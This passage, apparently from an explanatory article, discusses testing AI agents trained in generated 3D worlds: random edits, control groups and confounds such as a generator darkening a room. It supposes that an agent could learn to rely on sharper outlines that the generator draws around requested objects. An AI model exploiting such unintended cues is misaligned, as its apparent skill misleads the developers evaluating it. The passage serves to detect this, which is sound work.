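A generator might draw the objects it was asked for with slightly sharper outlines than the rest of the scene, and an agent could learn to seek sharp outlines. No caption would mention the outlines, so neither the language model's proposals nor a list of named objects would include them.

Random edits partly get around this, because nobody has to name what to change. Suppose a house contains 40 movable objects and each edit moves one of them at random. After 100 edits, the chance that at least one has moved the rug is 1 − (39/40)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The developer could then look for edits that made the agent miss a visible lantern. ACCEL also uses random edits, although a maze has far fewer things to change than a realistic house.

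Even this search could miss the sharp outline, since the generator might also draw it around the target in every edited world. Testing the agent in a real environment or a conventional simulator would remove the outline. The Qwen Team's tests in real environments have this advantage over SIMA 2's tests in further Genie 3 worlds. But if the agent did badly there, the developer would not know which change was responsible.

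### Moving only the rug

The final test assumes that only the rug's position differs between the old world and the new one. A generator asked to move the rug to the other side of the room might also change the light, the furniture or the route to the lantern. Text simulators can be imprecise too. On the Qwen Team's own benchmark, which compares simulated responses with real ones, its best model averaged 58.7 out of 100, and only 37.8 for web search.

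The developer can use controls to account for random differences between the generated houses. They could generate 20 houses from the original description, 20 with a chair moved and 20 with the rug moved. If the agent failed in one house from each of the first two groups and in 19 from the third, random differences would be very unlikely to explain the result.

A change that always came with the moved rug would be harder to rule out as the cause of a failure. For instance, the generator might darken the room whenever the lantern was not on a rug, and the agent might fail because it could not see the lantern. A person watching the episodes might notice the darkness. If doubt remained, the developer could rebuild that room in a conventional simulator, where a program can move the rug without changing the light.
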